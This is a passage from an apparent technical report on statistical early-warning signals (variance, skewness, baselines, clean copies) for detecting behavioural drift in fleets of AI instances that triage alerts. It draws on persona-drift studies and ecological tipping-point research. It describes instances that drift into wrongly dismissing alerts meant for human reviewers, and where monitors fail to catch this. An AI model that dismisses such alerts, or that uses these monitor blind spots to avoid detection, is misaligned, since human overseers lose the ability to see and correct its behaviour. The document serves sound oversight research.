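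Some behaviours are not a choice between two options, and *SPASM* (2026) describes a graded measure for them. A simulated client answers fixed questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before a conversation starts, and again at set points during it. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine distance between the lists for the new and original answers.

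However, a distance doesn't show the direction of a change, so an instance that has become more cautious can get the same score as one that has become less cautious. Cosine distance also grows roughly with the square of a small change. If the instances vary around their original behaviour, a tenfold rise in that variance therefore raises the mean distance tenfold and the variance of the distances a hundredfold. The rise in the mean distance would then be a warning, but the mean would also rise if every instance shifted by the same amount.

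### Asking a copy

Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) developed a way to question a working instance without disturbing it. They collected 57 long sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, most of them software work. They copied each session at chosen points, asked the copy one question and discarded it. They were testing whether models depart from their usual assistant manner during long sessions, for example by naming a favourite programming language instead of saying they have no preferences.

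To test an instance in a fleet, the operator would save its context, memory and working files and load them into a copy. The copy should not be able to use live tools or write to shared files. Otherwise its answers could reach other instances and become part of the coupling the operator is trying to study.

Questioning a live instance could change its state, and Ding and colleagues' results suggest that this takes little text. They scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 is the usual assistant manner. In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, sessions without inserted text scored 1.54 on average. Inserting a short exchange about converting units, unrelated to the model's manner, raised this to 2.00. A reminder of about 78 tokens raised it to 2.91, and the effect was still present about 100 messages later. A set of test alerts in a live session might therefore reset the drift that the operator wants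 to measure.

The same problem arises within a copy. If one copy answers 20 alerts in a row, its early answers can influence its later ones, and the formula for the noise no longer holds. Each answer should come from a different copy.

### Whether the score reflects the instance's own history

A score can be useless for V even if it detects drift. Ding and colleagues compared answers given after a real session with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. The real session usually moved the model away from its assistant manner, but a shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, moved it by almost the same amount. The average score therefore responded to real work in general and not to the particular history. In a fleet where every instance does real work, this effect would move the mean and add little to V.

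They also measured how much longer a model's answers became after a real session than after filler. Across 1,140 such comparisons, from three sessions and four models, differences between sessions accounted for only 2.9% of the variance. The variance was 0.048 between sessions and 1.634 within them, so an operator would have to average about 34 measurements per session to reduce the noise to the size of the differences between sessions. This figure is rough because it comes from only three sessions and part of the variation within a session may be real change.

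Questions must also leave room for the answer to change. When Ding and colleagues asked for facts such as 7 times 8, the real session made no difference for 21 of 22 models. An operator should likewise use borderline alerts, because small changes won't show up in alerts that every instance passes on to a human.

Measuring a model's internal activity may not avoid these problems. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open models that separates their usual assistant manner from other characters. A model's position along this direction is a graded measure, but the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of its variation. A reading taken during ordinary work would therefore mainly reflect what the last customer asked. Asking every instance the same question just before the reading removes that difference, but a question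 with a strong effect could also hide the effect of the instance's history.

The position correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, so it explained at most 27% of the variation. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of one model, Qwen3 32B, back towards the assistant end, the model did not go back to answering like an assistant. An operator worried about wrongly dismissed alerts should therefore measure dismissals and use internal activity only as a supplement.

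Another graded measure barely depends on its own value at the previous turn. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of a reference model at each turn of a conversation. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current difference. They found that b was negative and interpreted it as a force that pulls the model back.

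For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope b was −1.05. The fraction of a disturbance that remains after one turn is 1 + b, or about −0.05, which is close to zero. A series of independent random numbers would give a slope of −1, and the fit would explain half of the variation in the changes. Dongre and colleagues' fit explained 49%. Their result is therefore what one would expect if each turn's value were independent of the last, and a score of this kind cannot show slower recovery.

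An operator can check for memory by measuring the same instances several times, with ordinary work in between. If the instances' earlier and later scores are more strongly correlated over short gaps than over long ones, the score reflects a state that fades. If the correlation is the same over any gap, it may only reflect permanent differences between the instances' jobs.

An instance also needs time to build up a history. If it starts at its usual value, its variance after a time t is

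Var(z) = σ²/(2λ) × (1 − e^(−2λt))

With σ = 1, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance tenfold among long-running instances, but only from 0.43 to 0.91 among instances that are one time unit old. A fleet that restarts its instances often will therefore show a weaker signal, and a change in the average age of its instances can alter V even if λ stays the same. The operator should compare instances of similar age, preferably old ones.

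### Averaging over linked groups

Sometimes the only record from each instance is a single yes-or-no decision. Ecologists have the same problem with maps that show only whether each spot has vegetation. *Matrix coarse-graining*, an R Documentation page for a spatial warning signals package, cautions that the variance and skewness of such data can be spurious. It recommends *coarse-graining* the map first, which means dividing it into blocks and replacing each block with its average.

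Kéfi and colleagues divided a simulated dryland into blocks of five by five cells and counted the vegetated cells in each. They compared the counts with those from maps on which they had shuffled the cells at random. Shuffling doesn't change the variance of the individual cells, because it only moves them, but it does change the variance of the block counts. On a shuffled map nearly all blocks have close to the average count, whereas on a map with clusters of plants some blocks are full and others are empty.

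In a fleet, the counterpart of a block would be a group of linked instances, such as those that share a file. If each group has g instances, and r is the correlation between the decisions of two instances in the same group, then

Var(group share) = p(1 − p)/g × [1 + (g − 1)r]

Suppose 300 instances form 30 groups of ten, and 10% of the instances dismiss the alert. The variance in the share of each group that dismisses it is 0.009 if the decisions are unrelated and 0.033 if r = 0.3. In the second case, randomly reassigning the instances to groups brings the variance back to about 0.009, so the variance between the real groups is about 3.7 times the variance between random ones.

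This ratio is more useful than the variance of the groups alone, which still contains p(1 − p). Nijp, Temme and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, found this problem in maps of grass and forest in the Serengeti-Mara savannah in East Africa. They followed the usual rule for choosing the block size, enlarging the blocks until the distribution of grass cover had a single peak. Variance and skewness still closely followed the mean grass cover, and they called using these measures on such data "delicate at best". In Kéfi and colleagues' dryland, the variance of the blocks fell just before the collapse, much as p(1 − p) falls when p drops from a half towards zero.

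Coarse-graining a fleet also reduces 300 values to only 30, and it cannot work if every instance is linked to every other, because they then form a single group. Like Moran's I, the ratio cannot distinguish influence between instances from the effect of a shared customer. Asking each instance several times is better when the operator can do it.

### Graders, wording and timing

A choice between dismissing an alert and passing it on needs no grader, but an open-ended answer does. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers and misses 20% of bad ones. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the measured rate is 0.02 + 0.78p, and the variance of the true rates shrinks to 61% of its real size. This doesn't matter for a trend as long as the grader makes the same errors every time. But if the operator switches to a perfect grader between two snapshots, this part of V rises by 64% with no change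 in the fleet. Keeping the answers to the test questions avoids this problem, because one grader can then score all of them.

Ding and colleagues had five models grade the same answers. The average drift ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points depending on the grader, so even its direction varied. But with all five graders, the measured drift was greater in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A comparison made with one grader can therefore be informative even when the absolute scores are doubtful.

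The definition of the behaviour matters as much as the grader. Nijp and colleagues examined a satellite image of Sudan that showed bare soil, woody vegetation and a third type of cover, probably herbs. Vegetation covered 47% of the area if they counted the third type as bare soil and 80% if they counted it as vegetation. Under the yes-or-no formula, this choice alone would change the skewness from 0.12 to −1.5. A fleet operator has to make a similar choice when an instance passes on an alert but marks it as unimportant.

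Every instance should also receive the question in the same words. De Marzo and colleagues shifted β and h by changing only a prompt's opening lines. If half of a fleet received a wording that raised the dismissal rate by 6 percentage points, the difference would add 9 squared points to V, compared with a total V of only 2 for the invented fleet of six in the quiet month.

Measuring instances at different times has a similar effect. Masuda assumes one driver value for the whole snapshot, but the driver may change while an operator works through a fleet during a busy day. If the mean dismissal rate rises steadily by 6 points while the operator takes the measurements, the rise adds 6²/12 = 3 points² to V.

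Copying the instances largely solves this problem, because the operator can save the state of every instance at the same moment and question the copies later, in any order. Successive snapshots should also come from comparable times, such as the same hour on the same weekday. Nijp and colleagues give a similar warning about satellite images of seasonal landscapes, where the pattern of vegetation depends on the date.

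## Computing the variance when instances differ

Even a fine-grained score can reflect differences between instances that have nothing to do with recovery. If one customer's instructions allow its instances to dismiss duplicate alerts and another's do not, a healthy instance may usually dismiss 20% of alerts for the first customer and 5% for the second. This difference adds to V like any other spread. Nijp and colleagues describe the same problem in landscapes, where soil depth, soil chemistry and topography create their own vegetation patterns.

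### The exact split

Let θᵢ be the usual value of instance i at the current driver level and zᵢ its gap from that value, so that xᵢ = θᵢ + zᵢ. The instance's distance from the fleet mean is then

xᵢ − x̄ = (θᵢ − θ̄) + (zᵢ − z̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (θᵢ − θ̄)² + 2(θᵢ − θ̄)(zᵢ − z̄) + (zᵢ − z̄)². The usual values are fixed, while the gaps average zero over all the snapshots that chance could have produced, so the middle term averages zero too. Adding up the other two terms over the fleet and dividing by N − 1 gives the expected value of V:

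E[V] = S + Φ

The *structural term*, S = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄)² / (N − 1), is the variance of the usual values. The *fluctuation term*, Φ, is the average of Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² / (N − 1), and it was the only part of V in the earlier calculations for linked fleets. Masuda, who derived the split, points out that it is exact at any distance from a tipping point. The split requires only that the gaps average zero.

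Slowing down can make Φ grow without limit, but S stays finite. S can still change quickly near a saddle-node, because each small step of the driver moves the usual values by an amount proportional to 1/λ. These values move along the critical pattern, the combination of instances that recovers most slowly. S falls if this movement brings the instances closer together and rises if it spreads them apart.

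We cannot work out S and Φ from V alone. A V of 20 could mean S = 19 and Φ = 1 in a healthy fleet with varied jobs, or S = 1 and Φ = 19 in a fleet of near-identical instances close to a tipping point. Even if we knew Φ, we still could not tell whether a high value came from a low λ or a high σ.

Comparing the snapshot with random data doesn't help either. Shuffling the values leaves V unchanged, as in the dryland maps. Kéfi and colleagues also describe drawing new values from a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance, but this fixes V in advance. One snapshot with nothing to compare it to therefore can't show whether an abrupt change is near, however many instances it covers.

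### A variance that falls on the way to a tipping point

A trend across several snapshots can also mislead. In one of the models that MacLaren and colleagues simulated, the input a unit receives from the others is roughly proportional to the coupling strength times the unit's number of links, so well-connected units have higher usual values. Weaker coupling shrinks the inputs and the differences between them, which draws the usual values together and lowers S. S therefore falls as the network approaches collapse, because the units need this input to stay in their present state.

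A hypothetical fleet shows how large the effect can be. Suppose notes from human reviewers encourage each instance to pass on doubtful alerts. An instance's caution, x, follows dx/dt = Dk − x² plus noise of strength σ, where k is the number of reviewers who write notes for it and D is how much each reviewer writes. This is the earlier saddle-node equation with the sign of its right-hand side reversed. The usual value of x is √(Dk), its recovery rate is 2√(Dk), and every instance reaches its tipping point at D = 0.

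Half of a large fleet has one reviewer per instance and the other half has four. The instances are not linked, and σ = 0.1. The usual values are √D and 2√D, so S = D/4. Φ is the average of σ²/(2λ) over the two halves, which is 0.001875/√D. As the reviewers get busier and D falls, S shrinks in proportion to D, while Φ grows only as 1/√D.

The table gives the variances multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns use baselines measured precisely at D = 1. The next part explains these baselines.

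| D | λ with one reviewer | S | Φ | V | V after subtracting the baseline | V after dividing by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 250 | 1.9 | 252 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 62.5 | 3.8 | 66 | 66 | 2.8 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 23 | 148 | 5.6 |

The recovery rate falls to a quarter of its starting value and Φ quadruples, as it should. But V drops by 91%, so an operator might conclude that the fleet was becoming more consistent. V starts to rise only when D is below about 0.024. By then, according to Kramers' formula, an instance with one reviewer would jump after roughly 55 time units on average, so the rise would come too late to be of much use.

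### Subtracting a baseline

Bandara and colleagues use each unit's average over ℓ early snapshots as its baseline bᵢ. They then compute the variance across units of either the difference xᵢ − bᵢ or the ratio xᵢ/bᵢ, and neither version requires knowing which units are linked.

Masuda worked out what remains in the difference version. Let δᵢ be how far an instance's usual value has moved since the baseline, and Φ₀ the fluctuation term when the operator took the baseline. The expected variance is then

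E[V_Δ] = Var(δ) + Φ + Φ₀/ℓ

The initial differences are gone, and Φ is unchanged. The last term appears because the baseline snapshots also contain disturbances. It adds the same amount to every later value, so it doesn't create a trend, and it shrinks as ℓ grows.

The first term needs more care because it grows whenever the usual values move by different amounts. In the invented fleet, V_Δ rises 79-fold while Φ only quadruples. V_Δ now moves in the right direction, but almost all of its rise comes from the two halves of the fleet moving by different amounts, not from larger fluctuations.

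This uneven movement is relevant because the usual values move faster as λ falls near a saddle-node, but it can also occur with no tipping point ahead. Suppose a gradual change in the alerts raises the dismissal rate by 1 percentage point a month in half of a fleet and by 3 points a month in the other half, while λ stays fixed. V_Δ has then risen by 1 squared point after one month, 4 after two and 9 after three, and this steepening curve looks just like a warning. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals* that a driver that changes unevenly across a system can alter the system's variability for reasons unrelated to stability.

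One possible check, inferred from Masuda's result, is to subtract the previous snapshot instead of the first one. If the driver moves in equal steps, the steady drift in this example adds the same amount to the variance every month, 1 squared point. Near a saddle-node, that amount would grow with each step.

The ratio version does better in the invented fleet. Every usual value shrinks by the same factor, so division removes the structural term completely, and the remaining variance quadruples along with Φ. If the instances responded in different proportions, division would leave some of the structural term in place. Dividing by the baseline also cancels differences in units, which helps if the operator must score instances on different scales.

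However, small baselines make the ratios unstable. An instance that goes from dismissing 0.5% of alerts to 2% has a ratio of 4, while one that goes from 10% to 11.5% has a ratio of 1.15, although both rose by 1.5 percentage points. A few instances with small baselines could therefore account for most of the variance. The behaviour an operator fears is often rare at first, so many baselines would be close to zero, and subtracting the baseline would usually be safer than dividing by it.

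### What the simulations found

Bandara and colleagues tested both versions on four models: units with two stable states (the double-well model), species that benefit each other, an epidemic, and genes that regulate each other. The driver was either the coupling strength or a stress applied equally to every unit, and it either rose or fell. They simulated ten such conditions on each of 40 networks, which ranged from 29 street gangs in Montreal to 6,927 researchers linked by co-authored papers.

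The researchers measured trends with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a statistic rises at every step towards the tipping point and −1 if it falls at every step. When coupling declined in the double-well model, the raw variance fell towards the tipping point in all five example networks, while the difference and ratio versions rose. The average τ over the 40 networks was positive for both versions in all ten conditions, including when the researchers used only the half of the driver's range nearest the tipping point. Using baselines did not make skewness or Moran's I reliable.

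The raw variance had also done poorly in the earlier simulations by MacLaren and colleagues, succeeding in 54.3% of cases. They counted a statistic as successful if its rise became clearly steeper near the tipping point or if an early fall turned into a clear rise. Some of the raw variance's successes had little to do with fluctuations. When rising stress drove the double-well model, the best-connected units approached their tipping points first and moved away from the rest, which increased S.

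The same is probably true of much of the improvement that came from baselines. Three of the four models in Bandara and colleagues' tests had a noise strength of only 0.001. At that strength, even with λ at 0.1, an unlinked unit would vary around its usual value with a standard deviation of about 0.002, whereas an established species in the model has a value near 5. Fluctuations this small can hardly explain the rise in V_Δ when usual values move by much larger and unequal amounts.

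The growing epidemic is an exception because every unit's usual value is close to zero before an outbreak, so there is little uneven movement and V_Δ mostly reflects fluctuations. V_Δ still rose on average, but this was one of the two conditions where a steepening rise was hardest to detect. The tests therefore support V_Δ as a sign that a network is approaching a tipping point, but give weaker evidence that it measures slowing down. All the tests were simulations with fixed, two-way links of equal strength, and the links in a real fleet may have none of these properties.

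### Many units once, or one unit many times

Bandara and colleagues also used the simulations to compare V_Δ with the usual method of following one unit over time. At each driver value, they took up to 200 successive values from each of ten randomly chosen units per network and computed each unit's variance. The trend in this variance became clearer with more values, but even with 200 it was weaker on average than the trends in both V_Δ and the ratio version in all ten conditions.

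For a fleet, this would mean that one answer from each instance could be more informative than 200 answers from a single instance, though the two statistics measure different things. One unit's variance contains only its fluctuations, while V_Δ also includes differences in how far the units' usual values have moved. The study didn't test V_Δ against the movement of one unit's average away from its baseline, or against the movement of the whole network's average, and either would have been a fairer comparison. The single unit's successive values were also usually only one time unit apart, so near a tipping point they would contain overlapping information.

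Clarke and colleagues made a comparison without this complication. They simulated ten points on a ring, all with the same usual value, so S was zero and only fluctuations could produce a signal. For the record over time, they used the average of the whole ring and chose the length of the time window that gave the best results. They varied the strength of the links and the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the driver changed.

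Without links, the snapshot variance still gave some warning until this ratio was close to 1. The record over time failed once the ratio exceeded about 0.1, so snapshots worked with a driver roughly ten times faster. Unlike a snapshot, a time window mixes values from before and after the driver has moved.

Strong links reversed the result. Once disturbances were correlated over a distance about as long as the ring, the snapshots gave no useful warning, while the record over time worked as well as before if the driver was slow. This agrees with the earlier calculation for evenly linked fleets. With strong links and a fast driver, neither method worked.

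An operator with weakly linked instances and a fast-changing workload therefore has good reason to prefer snapshots, even if logs are available. Subtracting baselines cannot restore a signal that the links in a densely linked fleet have removed from Φ.

### Substitutes for a missing history

A baseline requires a few earlier measurements from each instance. With ℓ = 5, as in Bandara and colleagues' tests, a fleet of 300 needs 1,500 earlier measurements, and an operator who has kept none needs a substitute for the baseline. The uses below are inferences from the theory and from other fields, and the simulations did not include any AI fleet.

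Using **one earlier snapshot** as the baseline (ℓ = 1) is closest to the tested method, but the baseline's own fluctuations then add a full Φ₀ to every later value of V_Δ. If Φ grows tenfold and the usual values do not move unevenly, V_Δ grows from 2Φ₀ to 11Φ₀, or 5.5-fold. With five baseline snapshots, it grows 8.5-fold. Scoring errors also enter V_Δ twice, once from each snapshot.

An earlier snapshot is of little use for a fleet that replaces its instances every hour, and it becomes obsolete when a new model version changes the instances' usual values by different amounts. If the fleet was already near its tipping point when the operator took the earlier snapshot, Φ₀ is large and the later growth looks small.

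**A clean copy** provides a baseline without past measurements. The operator starts a new instance with the same model version, instructions, tools and customer settings, but with an empty context and memory, and asks it the same questions. If two instances dismiss 23% and 4% of the alerts and their clean copies dismiss 20% and 5%, the differences are +3 and −1 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline removes the spread due to the customers' instructions. The operator can also make the error in the baseline very small by measuring many clean copies.

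The remainder reflects all the effects of the instance's history, including lasting ones. An instance that has learned a customer's habits over several months may have settled into behaviour far from its clean copy's without anything being wrong. Differences in age between instances could also look like fluctuations, because long sessions can change a model's manner whatever they contain. Filling the copy's context with neutral text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did in their tests of long sessions, would remove some of the effect of session length.

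When instances share memory, the clean copy should read a version of the shared file from a time when it was known to be sound, or an empty one. In the earlier example of a common file of false alarms, the slow recovery was in the file, not in any single instance. A clean copy that reads the current file takes on the same errors as the working instance, so subtraction would hide the disturbance.

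Climate scientists must also choose whether to define background variability from an early part of a simulation or from a separate control run without the driver of change. Christiansen and Yang (2026) discuss this choice in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, using simulations of Atlantic Ocean circulation and sea ice, among other systems. They found that the indicators were generally sensitive to choices of method, and that some changed significantly only after the tipping point. An operator should therefore choose the baseline before looking at any trend.

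**Two snapshots at the same driver level** can remove S without any older record. If the snapshots are far enough apart for the disturbances to be unrelated, and the driver has not moved in between, subtracting one snapshot from the other cancels each instance's usual value. Masuda's formula then reduces to 2Φ, so half the variance of the differences is Φ. The operator would repeat this with another pair at a later driver level and compare the two results.

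Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024) support the general approach in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*. They found that brief, intense periods of measurement can often replace a continuous record for estimating how resilience has changed from one period to the next.

The gap between the paired snapshots matters, because the disturbances take longer to fade as λ falls. For unlinked instances and a gap t, half of the variance of the differences is

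σ²/(2λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

With t = 5 and σ = 1, this rises about fourfold, from 0.50 to 1.97, when λ falls from 1 to 0.1, while Φ grows tenfold. A longer gap would capture more of the increase in Φ but give the driver more time to change.

The **groups at different stress** suggested earlier, with light, medium and heavy workloads, must be otherwise alike. The operator can achieve this on average by dividing 300 instances into three groups at random before changing the workloads. Each group should have its own shared files, so that a disturbance in one group cannot reach another. Using copies on artificial traffic would be safer than using working instances, because the heavily loaded group might change behaviour abruptly.

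*Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* reports a comparison of this kind in nature, along flooding gradients at two Dutch sites. Spatial variance increased sharply near the tipping point at both sites, but the overall trend was statistically significant at only one. Places along a natural gradient can differ in many ways besides flooding, and ecologists cannot randomly assign them to flooding levels.

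Random assignment does not make S small, though. Suppose S is 20 in every group, and Φ is 2 under a light load and 4 under a heavy one. V then rises by 9%, from 22 to 24, but a variance estimated from 100 normally distributed values has a sampling error of about 14%, so the doubling of Φ would probably go unnoticed. If the operator first subtracted a precise clean-copy baseline that accounted for all the lasting differences, V would rise from 2 to 4, far more than the sampling error. Uneven responses to the heavier load could still add to that rise, so the operator would also need a pair of snapshots within each group to tell how much of it came from fluctuations.

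## Computing and reading the skewness

V squares every deviation, so it can't show whether the instances far from the mean lie above or below it. Skewness can. This matters near a saddle-node, where the pull back to normal is weaker on one side. In the equation dx/dt = u + x², the stable state is at −λ/2 and the unstable state at λ/2, a distance λ apart. If z is the gap from the stable state, the same equation reads

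dz/dt = −λz + z²

The pull towards the stable state is λ²/4 at z = λ/2, halfway to the unstable state, but three times as strong, 3λ²/4, at z = −λ/2. Random kicks therefore carry instances further towards the new state than away from it.

For small kicks, this equation gives a skewness of roughly

g₁ = 2s/λ = √2 σ / λ^(3/2)

where s is the standard deviation, √(σ²/(2λ)). With σ = 0.01, the skewness rises from 0.014 at λ = 1 to 0.16 at λ = 0.2 and 0.45 at λ = 0.1, where the approximation is already somewhat too low. V has grown fivefold by λ = 0.2, but a skewness of 0.16 is hardly more than the 0.14 by which chance typically shifts the skewness of 300 normally distributed values. An operator would usually notice the rise in V first.

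Skewness does have the advantage of being tied directly to the wait before a jump. The exponent in Kramers' formula for that wait, λ³/(3σ²), equals 2/(3g₁²) in this approximation. Stronger kicks raise both V and the skewness, but the rise in skewness also reflects a real increase in the risk of a jump. The two cases worked out earlier, with waits of about 800 and 1,800 time units, have skewnesses of 0.40 and 0.45 respectively, although their noise differs tenfold.

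These formulas apply to identical, unlinked instances near a saddle-node. At a pitchfork with two equivalent alternatives, the pull is equally strong on both sides, so the skewness stays near zero. Near a saddle-node, the skewness should be positive if the concern is that instances might start dismissing more alerts, and negative if they might start dismissing fewer.

Ecologists tested the idea in a simple model of vegetation that collapses under grazing. As the vegetation neared collapse, the variance across the landscape rose while the skewness peaked. They proposed this combination as an unambiguous sign of a coming shift, and found it whether seeds mostly landed nearby or often travelled far. To prevent the collapse, grazing had to be reduced quickly once the signal appeared.

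### Skewness from a limited number of answers

Scores based on a few yes-or-no answers are lopsided even in a healthy fleet. If every instance has the same dismissal rate p and answers k questions, the skewness of the scores is about

g₁ = (1 − 2p) / √(kp(1 − p))

With 20 questions, this skewness is 0.92 at a rate of 5% and 0.60 at 10%. A harmless rise in the mean rate from 5% to 10% would therefore lower the skewness by about a third, and could hide a growing tail.

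The method of questioning two temporary copies of each instance extends to three. If the copies' scores are aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ, then

μ₃ ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / N

Chance errors again cancel on average. Dividing by the 3/2 power of the covariance between two copies' scores gives an estimate of the skewness of the true rates. Those rates may still be skewed for a harmless reason, because a rate near zero has more room to rise than to fall.

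### A good result on irregular networks

The best evidence for skewness comes from the simulations by MacLaren and colleagues, who compared six statistics in ten conditions on 35 networks. They ran the same tests on a square lattice of 100 units, a regular grid like those used in most earlier studies. Success again means a clear upturn near the tipping point. The table includes kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, which measures how heavy the tails are.

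| Statistic | Success on 35 networks | Success on the square lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 76.3% of cases | 8 of 10 conditions |
| Skewness | 69.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Moran's I | 48.0% | 5 of 10 |
| Kurtosis | 42.3% | 1 of 10 |

Skewness also had the best trends of the six statistics over the half of the range nearest the tipping point. On the lattice, however, it stayed near zero in the conditions where it failed. Every unit on the lattice has four neighbours, so no group of units consistently diverges from the others.

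On the irregular networks, such a group did form. Under rising stress, the best-connected units pulled away, which raised V and stretched the upper tail. When units were about to collapse, the worst-connected ones usually fell away first. When weakening links caused the collapse, the well-connected units fell fastest and an existing upper tail shrank; this shrinkage also counted as a success. Most of this movement was a shift in the units' usual values and had little to do with a weaker pull on one side.

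Skewness can change in this way without any random disturbance, as an invented fleet of five instances shows. The instances receive notes from one, two, three, four and five reviewers respectively. Each instance's caution, x, follows dx/dt = k − u − x², where k is its number of reviewers and u is the workload. Caution settles at √(k − u), so the instance with one reviewer tips first, at u = 1. The skewness of the five settled values is −0.29 at u = 0, −0.55 at u = 0.9 and −0.75 at u = 1.

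This trend would give a useful warning only because the most weakly supported instance stands apart from the others. If all five had the same number of reviewers, their usual values would be identical and the skewness would be undefined. An operator therefore needs a reason to expect that the instances nearest the tipping point will separate from the rest in a particular direction.

Hard limits on the score can prevent that separation. In the simulated epidemic, each value was a probability of infection and could not exceed 1. The well-connected units had therefore never been far above the others, so skewness failed as the epidemic died out. An alert-sorting fleet has the same problem if nearly all instances pass on nearly all alerts.

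### Why a later test found it unreliable

In simulations by Bandara and colleagues, however, skewness rose as the system approached the tipping point in some conditions and fell in others. Subtracting a baseline or dividing by one didn't fix this inconsistency.

The choice of networks can't explain much of the difference, because 36 of the 40 networks that Bandara and colleagues used, including the square lattice, came from the earlier study. The models and their parameters were also the same. The earlier study measured trends over the second half of the range before the first unit tipped. Bandara and colleagues used the whole range, but they got much the same pattern when they repeated the test on the second half.

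The two studies differ mainly in the standard they applied. MacLaren and colleagues ranked the statistics against each other, and skewness came near the top even though it failed in three cases out of ten. It did well on the two models with sudden large jumps and had mixed results on the epidemic and the gene network. Bandara and colleagues looked for a statistic that rises in every condition, and the baseline-referenced variance did so on average while skewness did not. Both conclusions can be right, but the second standard is more relevant to an operator who doesn't know what kind of tipping point lies ahead.

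The five instances also show why subtracting a baseline helps little with skewness. After the operator subtracts each instance's value at u = 0, the variance of the differences starts at zero and grows. But skewness depends only on the shape of the distribution of differences, not their size, so it is already −0.86 after the first tiny increase in workload and reaches −1.34 at the tipping point. If the measurements had any noise, it would dominate those first tiny differences, and the skewness could start at almost any value.

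### Why the sign can flip

Masuda gives a further reason for caution when instances are linked. Close to the tipping point, one critical pattern v dominates the snapshot, so each instance's value is approximately

xᵢ = γvᵢ + a bounded remainder

The amplitude γ is a single random number for the whole fleet, and its typical size grows without limit as λ falls to zero. V contains γ² and grows with it. In the skewness, γ³ in the numerator meets |γ|³ in the denominator, so only the sign of γ survives:

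g₁ → +K or −K, where K is the skewness of the numbers vᵢ

The two signs are equally likely, so the average over many possible snapshots is zero and the standard deviation is |K|, as large as the signal. Subtracting a fixed baseline changes only the bounded remainder, so the limit stays the same.

In the fleet with one hub and 100 spokes, the hub moves ten times as far as each spoke in the critical pattern. The skewness of one high value and 100 equal lower ones is 99/10, so the limit is +9.9 if the hub is displaced upwards and −9.9 if downwards. Two snapshots taken well apart could show opposite extremes even though the fleet was equally close to its tipping point both times.

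The next table shows how close to the tipping point this fleet must be before the limit matters. The values are calculated with the distance between the hub and the average spoke set one standard deviation from its usual value of zero, and without any chance asymmetry among the spokes.

| λ | Expected V | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52σ² | ±0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.70σ² | ±1.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.5σ² | ±7.1 |
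| Limit as λ reaches 0 | No bound | ±9.9 |

At λ = 0.1, a skewness of 0.08 is too small to detect, since chance alone typically shifts the skewness of 101 normal values by about 0.24. At λ = 0.01, the hub's effect is large, but the links are within 1% of their critical strength. Masuda cautions that large random fluctuations may push a real system out of its state before it gets close enough to the critical strength to show the limiting values.

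Further from the tipping point, the instances' usual values can also determine the sign of the skewness. If the hub normally dismisses far more alerts than the spokes do, the skewness stays positive until the random movements become larger than that difference. This is probably why skewness could trend steadily in the simulations, where noise was weak and usual values differed a lot.

The theory also leaves out the asymmetry that was the original reason for using skewness. Its equations are linear, so the pull back to normal is equally strong on both sides. If the pull were weaker on the side towards the new state, γ would spend more time there and the odds would no longer be even. But a snapshot of a tightly linked fleet would still contain only one value of γ, and a single draw can't show whether a distribution is asymmetric. A snapshot of 300 unlinked instances, or of many separate groups,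 contains many draws, so the original argument for skewness is strongest where instances hardly influence each other.

The coefficient of variation, the other leading statistic in the earlier benchmark, doesn't have a sign problem, but it stops growing near the tipping point, where γ appears in both the spread and the mean and so cancels. In the hub fleet it levels off at about 0.82. Kurtosis and Moran's I also settle at values that depend on the network, and an operator who doesn't know the critical pattern can't tell whether to expect a rise or a fall.

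### When a few instances have already changed

The largest skewness that 101 values can have is 9.9, and a single broken instance among 100 identical ones produces exactly that. More generally, skewness often means that a minority has already changed. Suppose, as in the earlier rollout example, that a share p of the fleet has moved up by Δ, now measured in units of the usual standard deviation, and that both parts of the fleet have the usual, symmetric spread. Then

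V = 1 + p(1 − p)Δ² and g₁ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)Δ³ / V^(3/2)

where V is relative to its value before the change. For Δ = 4, this gives:

| Share that has changed | V | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 8% | 2.18 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 3.56 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0 |

V rises throughout, while the skewness peaks at a share of about 8% and then falls. Ecologists proposed this combination as an unambiguous signal in the vegetation model. In a fleet, a gradual rollout of a new model version would produce the same combination with no tipping point nearby.

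The simulated benchmarks don't address this problem, because both teams discarded every snapshot taken after the first unit tipped. An operator can't do that without already knowing which instances have tipped.

The first check is to plot the scores. With Δ = 4, the changed instances form a separate cluster, whereas a weaker pull on one side produces a tail that thins out gradually. The plot helps less when the change is small. If 10% of instances have moved by two standard deviations, the clusters overlap and the skewness is 0.36, close to the 0.40 that an approaching saddle-node produced in the earlier example.

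The operator can then check what the instances in the tail have in common, since a shared model version, server or customer suggests a common cause. If an instance's clean copy gets the same unusual score, the cause is in the set-up. If the clean copy scores normally, the cause is in what the working instance has accumulated, or in a shared file that the clean copy did not read.

Measuring the tail again shows whether the instances in it are returning. Scores that were high through luck in the answers fall back at once when measured on a new set of copies. True fluctuations shrink more slowly, while other instances should drift into the tail. At λ = 0.1, about 61% of a small gap remains after 5 time units and 5% after 30. Instances that have settled into a new state stay there. A second measurement taken too soon can't distinguish slow recovery from no recovery, especially for instances close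 to the unstable state, which return even more slowly than these figures suggest.

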